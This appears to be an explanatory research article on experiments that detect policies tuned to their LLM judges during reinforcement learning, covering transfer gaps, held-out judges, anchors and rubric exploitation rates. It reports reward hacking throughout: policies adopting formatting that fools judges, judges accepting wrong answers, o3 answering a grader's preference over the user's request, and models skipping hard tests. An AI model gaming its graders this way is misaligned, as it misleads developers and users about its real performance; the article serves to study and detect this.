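# Experiments that detect grader-specific behavior in trained policies

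## What it means for a policy to be tuned to its judge

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the score the reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Most other writing can't be checked this way, so developers have a second model, the judge, grade each output. Judges make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them, either while learning the task or instead of learning it. A policy is tuned to its judge when this makes its scores rise more than its work improves.

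### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes a case found by accident. Su's team was comparing 16 training runs, which combined four base models with four reward mixes, for a project on teaching models to abstain from unanswerable questions. In one run, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on the factual questions in HotpotQA. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the reference answer, and the policy received a reward of 1 for a verdict of "correct" and 0 for anything else. The team also tested the policy during the run on questions from SimpleQA, which were not used in training. For about 400 training steps, GPT-4o accepted roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers. A few hundred steps later, it accepted roughly 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

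That figure was hard to believe. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each. Su sampled from a cleaned-up version of 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues published that version in *SimpleQA Verified* (September 2025), and the best frontier model they tried scored 55.6 out of 100 without web search. A model with four billion parameters has little way to learn obscure facts by practicing on other questions.

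Su then checked whether each answer contained the reference answer, or at least its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference. Of the roughly 47 accepted answers, about 40 (85%) lacked it. (The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the results table gives it as a share of all answers.) Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3% of the model's answers and 8.0% had contained the reference, so by this check training had not made the model more accurate. Su does not explain why the training curve reached 95% when the final sample reached only 31.3%, and the detailed analysis is based entirely on the lower figure.

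The change was in the answers' style. They had become longer and now included headers, bold type, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. GPT-4o's grading was also stable. When it regraded the same SimpleQA answers five times, the acceptance rate stayed within about a percentage point of 33%. Haas and colleagues had already found that the original SimpleQA grading prompt, which Su's team used for the reward, gave unstable grades to some long, elaborated answers, but the style Su's policy learned received grades that were stable and wrong.

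To test whether style alone raised the grades, Su had GPT-4o add structure to answers from several runs without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained Qwen3-4B rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA. With GPT-5 as the rewriter, it rose to 20.0%, while the suspect run slipped from 31.3% to 30.0%, as one would expect if its answers had already gained all they could from layout. But the evidence is less clear than Su's account suggests. Under the GPT-4o rewrite, the suspect run gained 10 points on SimpleQA, about as much as the others did. Su also reports no reference match for the rewritten answers, so the stronger models may have corrected a few facts while rewriting.

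Su's team later switched to a five-line grading prompt and never saw the problem again. That is mildly reassuring, but the team uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a slower and smaller version of the same drift might go unnoticed.

The most important detail of this case for experimental design is that the SimpleQA questions were new to the policy. Testing on unseen questions is the standard protection against memorized answers, but it didn't help here because a style of answering works on any question. The policy used the same style on SimpleQA, and the same judge rewarded it. To expose tuning to a judge, an experimenter has to change the judge or add a check that doesn't rely on it. A held-out judge is one whose scores never influenced training or the choice of checkpoint. An anchor compares answers with the known right answer, and its results are never shown to a judge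 or used in training. Su's word match was a rough anchor, and it caught the problem even though GPT-4o had been given the right answer when grading.

### How a verdict becomes an update

Su's team trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that most of the experiments below also use. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers. The judge scores every one of them. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

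$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage. The update makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. An answer is therefore valued only relative to the other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO runs often draw many answers per prompt.

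In a group of eight answers with yes-or-no verdicts, if the judge accepts one answer, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the other seven get about −0.35 each (using the sample standard deviation). If the judge accepts six, each of the six gets only about 0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Only the scores enter this calculation, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same advantage as a right one would have.

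For open-ended work developers often break the verdict into a rubric, a weighted checklist written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific prompt, then trained with GRPO on 16 answers per prompt. In one of their variants the judge decides item by item whether the answer meets the criterion, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight:

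$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge ticks it and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also allows items with negative weight, which earn credit when the answer avoids them.

A rubric makes the standard explicit, but a judge still decides whether an answer meets each item. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoided pitfalls at 0.9. If a rubric has one item of each kind and the essential item asks for a drug and its dose, an answer might name the drug but omit the dose, miss the optional item and meet the other two. A strict judge would award 1.6 out of 2.9, or 0.55, while a judge that accepts the answer without the dose would award 2.6, or 0.90. Within a group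 of answers, that one lenient decision can determine which answer the policy learns from.

### Four readings of a rising score

When the training judge's scores rise over a run, the policy may simply be getting better at the task. Often it is improving, but some of the rise is spurious. Mahmoud and colleagues treat real improvement and growing exploitation of the judge's errors as two effects that occur together. The explanations that follow can therefore all be partly true of the same run.

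Some of the climb may come from errors that only the training judge accepts. It's tempting to picture a policy that has figured out its judge, but nothing so elaborate has to happen. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems against judges known to accept certain empty non-answers. GRPO can reinforce such a pattern only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge happens to accept it. The expected number of rewarded instances per training step, which they call exposure, is therefore

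$$N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts (here, the share of problems on which it accepts that pattern). With their 256 answers per step, a pattern that turns up in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time collects about three rewards per step. Each reward makes the pattern a little more common, and so the next reward comes sooner.

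This product predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first. Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of them the policy came to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, because where correct answers are rare, an accepted non-answer may be the only response in its group of eight to earn a reward, and training then reinforces it very strongly.

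The result shows that two frequencies measured before training are enough to predict which flaw comes first. It does not prove that the policies had no notion of a judge, since the experiment did not look for one. It is also unclear how often these flaws emerge in ordinary training. Before fine-tuning, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them by fine-tuning first. They also trained without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

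Such errors are specific to a judge because false-positive rates differ so much between judges. One of the seven judges accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while another accepted two of them on more than 60%. A policy that learned its tricks from the lenient judge would gain almost nothing from them under the strict one. Rescoring the same outputs with held-out judges relies on this difference, and the transfer gap is the part of the gain that disappears under those judges.

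Other errors get past judges of every kind. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a policy training on school arithmetic. The problem asks how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 and explains each step clearly, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with several times as many parameters as the policy accepted the answer. It has no odd formatting or empty phrases to give it away, so a judge that grades without a reference answer has to redo the sum to find the error.

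In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model answer similar problems, judge its own answers without a reference, and train on those preferences. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. (Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, so the size of the gap is not typical.) Judges from two other model families, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers as training went on. An experimenter with only those judges would have seen the gain partly confirmed and could reasonably have called it real improvement. Only an anchor can distinguish real improvement from a shared blind spot, a kind of error that judges from different families all accept. Open-ended tasks that call for rubrics rarely have an anchor.

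It is unclear which side of this distinction Su's case falls on. The anchor shows that most of the accepted answers were wrong. But no judge other than GPT-4o rescored them, so it is unknown whether the headers and bullets would have led other judges to accept them too.

The remaining possibility is that a policy represents its grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, and acts on what it believes the grader will reward. This concerns why the policy behaves as it does, so its outputs may be good or bad. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and reserves the term for policies whose beliefs about the grader guide their behavior, so high reward alone does not qualify. The paper gives a small, hand-picked example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The user asks for a random odd number, but stray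 metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader, disregards the request and answers 4.

Usually there is no such conflict to observe. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a policy that aims to do the task and one that aims for the grader's approval produce the same outputs, and neither a held-out judge nor an anchor can distinguish them. A policy can also exploit a grader without seeking reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, that a model can learn the narrow habit of marking difficult software tests to be skipped without reasoning about reward. To find out whether beliefs about the grader matter, experimenters have to change those beliefs, through the prompt or further training, and see whether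 the behavior changes with them. They can also look for the grader in the model's written reasoning and internal activations, but finding it there doesn't establish that the policy acts on it.

The table gives the result to expect from each design if one reading accounted for the whole rise in score.

| Design | Real improvement | Errors only the training judge accepts | Errors every judge accepts | Reward-seeking |
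|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the outputs with held-out judges | Scores rise | Scores stay flat | Scores rise | Either |
| Check the answers against an anchor | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stays flat | Accuracy stays flat | Either |
| Change what the policy believes about its grader | No shift toward the grader | No shift toward the grader | No shift toward the grader | Behavior follows the new belief |
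| Look for the grader in reasoning and activations | No trace needed | No trace needed | No trace needed | Trace expected, perhaps only in activations |

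## Measuring the transfer gap between the training judge and a fresh one

Rescoring a policy's outputs with a judge it never trained on requires only saved checkpoints and a second judge. But several small choices in the procedure can create a spurious gap or hide a real one.

### The procedure

1. Save the policy before reinforcement learning begins (step 0) and again at steps chosen in advance.
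2. Have every saved checkpoint answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and store the answers, so that each judge grades identical text.
3. Grade the stored answers with the training judge, using the grading prompt that produced the reward, and then with one or more held-out judges.
4. If right answers exist, check the stored answers against them too. This is the anchor.
5. For each judge and for the anchor, subtract the step-0 result from the later result, and compare these gains.

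The last step uses gains because judges differ in strictness. If one judge passes 60% of the untrained policy's answers and another passes 50%, training can't have caused the difference, and subtracting each judge's step-0 pass rate removes it.

Sampling settings can change the measured gap. Wang measured the accuracy of two policies before reinforcement learning and again at step 50. With random sampling, as in training, accuracy rose by 13 and 23 points. When the policies took the most probable word each time, it rose by 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Training had mostly made the policies more consistently give the answers they already favored. The same thing happened when Wang rewarded right answers instead of a judge's verdicts. An experimenter who gave the judge random samples but checked answers built from the most probable words against the anchor could therefore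 find a gap that has nothing to do with the judge.

Anchors are sometimes wrong too. Wang at first counted an answer as correct only if it ended in the required format. Some policies dropped that format during training, so their correct answers began to count as wrong. A less strict parser fixed most of this, but Wang then reread 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the parser had marked wrong, and 17 were right.

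### From two gains to one gap

Let $S_{\text{train}}(t)$ be the average score that the training judge gives the outputs of checkpoint $t$, and $S_{\text{held}}(t)$ the average from a held-out judge on the same outputs and a common scale. The transfer gap at step $T$ is a difference of two differences:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \big[S_{\text{train}}(T) - S_{\text{train}}(0)\big] - \big[S_{\text{held}}(T) - S_{\text{held}}(0)\big]$$

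It is zero when both judges see the same improvement, and equals the whole gain when the held-out judge sees none.

Researchers made this comparison before they used prompted language models as judges. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores rose together at first, then the held-out model's score fell behind. The paper reports that further gains stopped transferring after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues warned that the test was inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same places.

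Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted many more measurements than human labelers could affordably provide. They let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people and called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

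$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues read the gap between the scores as the extent to which the policy exploited the proxy. It was almost the same for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

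In this setup, the gold model is both the held-out judge and the anchor, since its score is true by definition. On real tasks, the held-out judge and the anchor are separate, and the judge can be wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. A transfer gap can appear earlier, while both are still rising.

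### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A policy trains against one judge, and an experimenter rescores its answers with a held-out judge and an anchor.

| Measure | Step 0 | End of training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, training judge | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Pass rate, held-out judge | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| True accuracy (anchor) | 50 | 52 | 2 |

The transfer gap is 30 − 10 = 20 points. This part of the 30-point rise is error specific to the training judge. Of the 10 points that transferred, 2 are real improvement according to the anchor. The other 8 are error shared by both judges, and without the anchor they would have looked real too. A later section covers this shared error, the judge–truth gap, in detail.

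This arithmetic makes two assumptions, neither of which holds exactly. The first is that each point of true accuracy adds one point to both pass rates. The second is that every error that raised the held-out judge's pass rate also raised the training judge's by the same amount.

Suppose the training judge initially accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while the held-out judge accepts 80% and 20%. If half the answers are right, the starting pass rates are 60% and 50%. Under either judge, a right answer is only 60 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, so a two-point gain in accuracy raises each pass rate by 1.2 points. The more careful split is therefore 20, 8.8 and 1.2 points, where the 1.2 comes from better accuracy.

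That correction is small because the two judges discriminate equally well. A noisier held-out judge causes more trouble. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, use a quantity called Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Let $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$, where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. If a judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, its pass rate rises by $J$ points for each point of accuracy. Suppose the training judge has $J = 0.9$, a held-out judge has $J = 0.5$, and the policy's accuracy rises by 10 points. The pass rate then rises by 9 points under the training judge and 5 under the held-out judge, which leaves a transfer gap of 4 points even though the policy exploited nothing.

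The transfer gap can also look too small if the held-out judge passes more wrong answers as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Measuring a judge's accuracy before training doesn't rule this out, so they recommend reporting its error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

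Averages also don't show which answers each judge accepted. The held-out judge's extra passes might include wrong answers that the training judge rejected, which are not shared errors. An experimenter who has stored the outputs can compare the verdicts answer by answer. In rubric training, the verdicts can also be compared on each rubric item, as in the exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues, explained in the next section.

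### Correcting for ceilings

A training judge that already passes 85% of answers at step 0 can't show a gain above 15 points, however thoroughly the policy learns to exploit it. When an anchor is available, the fooled fraction corrects for this. Wang defines it as

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate at step 0. The numerator is the rise in the rate and the denominator is the most it could have risen. At $h = 0$ the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did before training, and at $h = 1$ it accepts all of them.

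In the invented example, if the judges still accept right answers at their original rates, the training judge's false-positive rate must have risen from 30% to 90% and the held-out judge's from 20% to about 38%. The fooled fractions are 0.86 and 0.23.

Two of Wang's judges show why the denominator matters. Both graded the same half-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 45% to 99% for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and from 27% to 86% for the 3-billion-parameter judge. The raw rise was greater for the larger judge (60 points against 54), but the smaller judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by the end, and its fooled fraction was higher (0.98 against 0.82).

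A judge's false-positive rate depends on its cutoff score for accepting an answer. Wang's judges gave graded scores, so for every pairing of policy and judge he chose the cutoff that accepted the same 80% share of correct answers at step 0, then kept it fixed.

The measure can no longer distinguish between judges when it is close to 1. Wang wanted to know whether a policy would fool an even smaller judge more, but the comparison run was already at 0.965, which left almost no room for an increase. Another weakness is that the pool of wrong answers changes as a policy learns, because the policy solves the easy problems first. Wang checked for this by recomputing $h$ on 324 problems that both his policies had got wrong in every sample before training, and the results barely changed.

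The fooled fraction can also be computed for held-out judges. Wang collected wrong answers that had passed judges from the Qwen family and gave them to a Llama judge that had not been used in those runs. The errors that policies learned against the smallest and weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred. On those answers, the Llama judge's fooled fraction was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other, where a negative value means it accepted them less often than wrong answers from before training. For answers that had passed the two larger Qwen judges, the fraction ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, though the higher values include some correct answers that the parser had misread as wrong.

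### Changing the prompts as well as the judge

A training score can also rise because the policy has memorized good answers to its training prompts. To separate this from tuning to the judge, an experimenter measures the gain in four conditions, pairing training prompts and new prompts with the training judge and a held-out judge. Each set of prompts needs its own step-0 baseline. Extending the invented example, the gains might look like this:

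| | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 36 | 16 |
| New prompts | 30 | 10 |

Moving to new prompts lowers the gain by 6 points under either judge, which suggests memorization. Changing the judge lowers it by 20 points on either set of prompts, which suggests tuning to the judge. If the gain were 36 with the training judge on the training prompts and 10 in every other case, the policy would have memorized answers to particular prompts that only the training judge accepts.

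Many projects test the policy on new prompts but not with a new judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that scores rose on new prompts as well as training prompts, which is evidence against memorization. But the same judge graded both, and the paper acknowledges that it has no measurements from other judges. Su's policy would have passed this test, since GPT-4o's grades rose on SimpleQA questions that the policy had never trained on.

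Bai and colleagues had to separate the same two causes. Their reward model predicted much larger improvements than people reported after talking with the policies. But the reward model had scored single replies to prewritten conversations, while people had held whole conversations with the policies. When Bai and colleagues used the reward model to score those live conversations, a large part of the discrepancy disappeared. Only the rest could reflect a difference between the reward model's scores and people's judgments of the same text.

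### What makes a judge held out

A held-out judge has, by definition, had no influence on training, but it can still share errors with the training judge.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the relation between judges matters. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text each copy was trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

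Next, a policy wrote 64 summaries of each post, one reward model picked its favorite, and the others scored that pick. No policy training took place, so any gap came from selection alone. The average score, which started at 0.67 for a single random summary, rose by these amounts:

| Who scored the chosen summary | Gain | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 2.21 | – |
| Models from the same pretraining copy | 1.96 | 0.25 |
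| Models from a different pretraining copy | 1.68 | 0.53 |

A judge from the same pretraining run as the training judge would have revealed less than half of the gap found by a judge from a different run. Even the larger figure is probably too low, since all 25 models were trained on the same preference data. For their reinforcement learning runs, Eisenstein and colleagues used two more evaluators: a larger reward model fine-tuned on the same data and a prompted model that was not trained on it. The prompted model's ratings showed more cases where quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Some errors appeared in every reward model, so comparing the reward models with each other could not have exposed them.

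Current experiments often use evaluators closely related to the training judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies against either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B and grades them all with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B counts as a fresh judge because it is used only for evaluation, but it belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so policies trained against GPT-OSS-20B may have an advantage in the final grades.

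Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, ties the training judge more closely to the evaluator. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges with access to the reasoning of a stronger gold-standard judge, trained policies against those judges, and had the gold-standard judge grade the results. The policies produced adversarial outputs that scored well with both kinds of judge and on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. A small transfer gap is therefore weak evidence of real improvement when the training judge has learned from the evaluator.

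Repeated use also makes a held-out judge less reliable as a check. Each time a team looks at the held-out score and then changes the reward or drops a run, it optimizes against that judge by hand. After enough rounds, the judge is part of the training process even though it never supplied a reward. One remedy is to reserve a judge that nobody consults until the training recipe is final. But independent judges are scarcer than the number of available models suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

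### Scales, intervals and the choice of checkpoint

Subtracting each judge's score at step 0 removes a constant difference between judges, but not a difference in units. A two-point rise on a ten-point scale isn't equivalent to a two-point rise on a reward model's open-ended scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and rescaled the proxy scores against a validation set. Wang's judges answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution was correct. He converted the difference between their raw scores for the two words into an estimated probability of correctness, using a curve fitted to answers from before training.

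Fitting the calibration to the untrained policy's outputs is important because a calibration fitted to the trained policy's outputs could discount the errors the experiment is meant to detect.

Win rates avoid the problem of units. Eisenstein and colleagues showed their prompted evaluator an answer from before training and one from after, and asked which was better. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority, so that a preference for whichever answer came first couldn't decide the result. However, noise in a judge's verdicts pulls its win rates toward 50%, which can look like a transfer gap.

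Confidence intervals must account for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to one prompt. By the usual formula, eight such answers carry as much information as $8 / (1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$ independent ones. The standard solution is to resample whole prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the answers and verdicts for each prompt together, and recompute the transfer gap. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recomputed gaps gives the interval.

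That interval describes one trained policy, and another run with the same settings can turn out quite differently. Wang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the same judge four times. The fooled fraction passed 0.5 at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs, and had not passed it by step 150 in the fourth. A claim about a training method therefore needs several seeds, with each run counting as one observation.

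The choice of checkpoint can bias the gap too. Teams often keep the checkpoint that the training judge scores highest, and part of its lead is luck. Gao and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model in which the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, a checkpoint that leads the average on the proxy score can expect only part of that lead in true score:

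$$\text{expected true lead} = \text{proxy lead} \times \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

Here $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$ are the variances of the true score and the noise. If the two are about equal, about half of the winning checkpoint's lead over the average checkpoint is noise. A held-out judge won't reproduce that half, so the transfer gap will be larger at the winning checkpoint than at a typical one.

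Choosing the step in advance avoids this bias. Selecting on one set of prompts and measuring on another removes the effect of lucky prompts but not of the judge's consistent preferences, and the 64-summary experiment shows how large a gap those preferences can produce through selection alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the final and the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the held-out judge shrinks the gap, because that judge's measured gain then includes some luck.

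## Held-out judge panels in rubric-based training

Grading with a rubric produces a separate verdict on each criterion, so experimenters can compare more than one overall score. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used these verdicts to track which criteria a policy learned to satisfy according to its training judge, and how many of those newly credited criteria three held-out judges rejected.

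### Four training runs and three outside judges

The team trained the policy, an open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. All other settings were the same, so any difference between the two runs in a domain comes from the judge or from chance. Chance is hard to rule out because the team trained each configuration only once.

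The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Its members graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge, so the panel's reward and the training judge's reward are on the same scale. The difference between their gains is a transfer gap.

"Weak" and "strong" refer to a judge's agreement with this panel. Before training, several candidate judges graded the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts per domain. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains, while GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria. Larger judges did not always agree with the panel more often. GPT-OSS-20B matched it on 90% of medical and 91% of science criteria, but the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B matched it on only 62% and 68%, mostly because it marked too many criteria as met. This may be why *QUBRIC*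 (2026) found that three training judges of different sizes, one of them a frontier model, produced policies of comparable quality.

The panel's verdicts only approximate expert judgment. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with those of medical and science experts on about 3,000 criteria per domain, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's unanimous verdict scored about 80 out of 100 in both domains, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. GPT-OSS-120B also scored 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, the expert labels don't establish which is right. The experts had also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy a rubric judge.

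### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues compared verdicts at checkpoints 25 training steps apart, on 300 test prompts per domain. For each criterion that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, they asked whether the panel rejects it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate at } t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

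Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training judge newly credits at checkpoint $t$. $R_t$ is the subset of $C_t$ that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$.

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The panel unanimously rejects the first, splits over the second and accepts the third. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%, because only unanimous rejections count. The paper therefore describes its rates as lower bounds, which holds as long as the panel rarely rejects a criterion that the answer meets. Requiring unanimity also makes the measure less sensitive to errors shared within a model family. The two training judges and GPT-5.4 all come from OpenAI, and if GPT-5.4 shares a training judge's mistake, that mistake doesn't count as exploitation.

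| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In training against the weak judge, the panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then fell to 0.35. The weak judge's own reward kept rising in both domains. In training against the strong judge, the panel's reward and the judge's own reward stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel's reward was higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

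### Why the trend says more than the level

New credits contain many errors even when a policy has learned nothing, so a rate of 39% at the first checkpoint does not by itself show that the policy had already learned to exploit its judge. An invented example illustrates this.

Suppose a policy's answers meet 250 of 1,000 equally weighted criteria. On each grading, the judge accepts, at random, 90% of the met criteria and 10% of the unmet ones, so it credits 225 correctly and 75 wrongly. If the judge grades the same answers again, with no training in between, it credits some criteria that it rejected the first time. These new credits include 250 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 22.5 met criteria and 750 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 67.5 unmet ones. Wrong credits are thus 75% of the new credits, although they are only 25% of all credits and 7.5% of all criteria.

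The judge had already credited most of the met criteria, so few of them could be newly credited. The actual figures show a similar contrast. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, whereas 39% and 63% of new credits were wrong at the first checkpoint. The paper calls the smaller figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of all criteria, not of the unmet ones. The starting level therefore depends heavily on how noisy the judge is and how many criteria are still unmet.

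Comparing a run with its own first checkpoint removes much of this, but a rising exploitation rate may still mean only that real progress has slowed. Suppose the policy in the example learns to meet 50 more criteria between two checkpoints. These add 40.5 correct new credits, and the exploitation rate is 50%. If the policy then stops improving, the rate rises to 70%, although the judge is no easier to fool.

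The reward in the weak-judge runs is evidence against this explanation. In the example, the judge's total score stops rising when the policy stops improving, because old errors disappear as fast as new ones arrive. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising after the panel's had stalled, so the policy was accumulating credits that the panel did not confirm. Some of the 26-point rise in the medical exploitation rate could still come from slower progress, and the published analysis doesn't separate that effect from the accumulation of unconfirmed credits.

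Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, avoid the problem by counting every criterion that the training judge marks as met and a held-out judge marks as unmet, whether or not the credit is new. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers. After 600 steps of medical training, GPT-4o-mini marked 88% of the criteria as met for the largest policy's answers, and Claude Sonnet marked 49%. GPT-4o-mini alone marked 41.5% of all criteria as met, while Claude Sonnet alone marked only 2.5%.

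Yang and colleagues also decline to interpret the size of the gap between judges, since a constant difference in strictness could account for it. Their evidence is that one judge's curve falls while the other's rises. They acknowledge that this could also happen if the held-out judge's errors change as the policy changes. For example, Claude Sonnet might score more harshly as answers become more formulaic. They therefore also read answers from late in training and found them full of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

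### Checking against other rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote. GPT-4.1 did the grading. Both runs started at 0.214. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed about level. (The paper puts the weak run's loss at 25% of its earlier gain, but its table gives 19%.)

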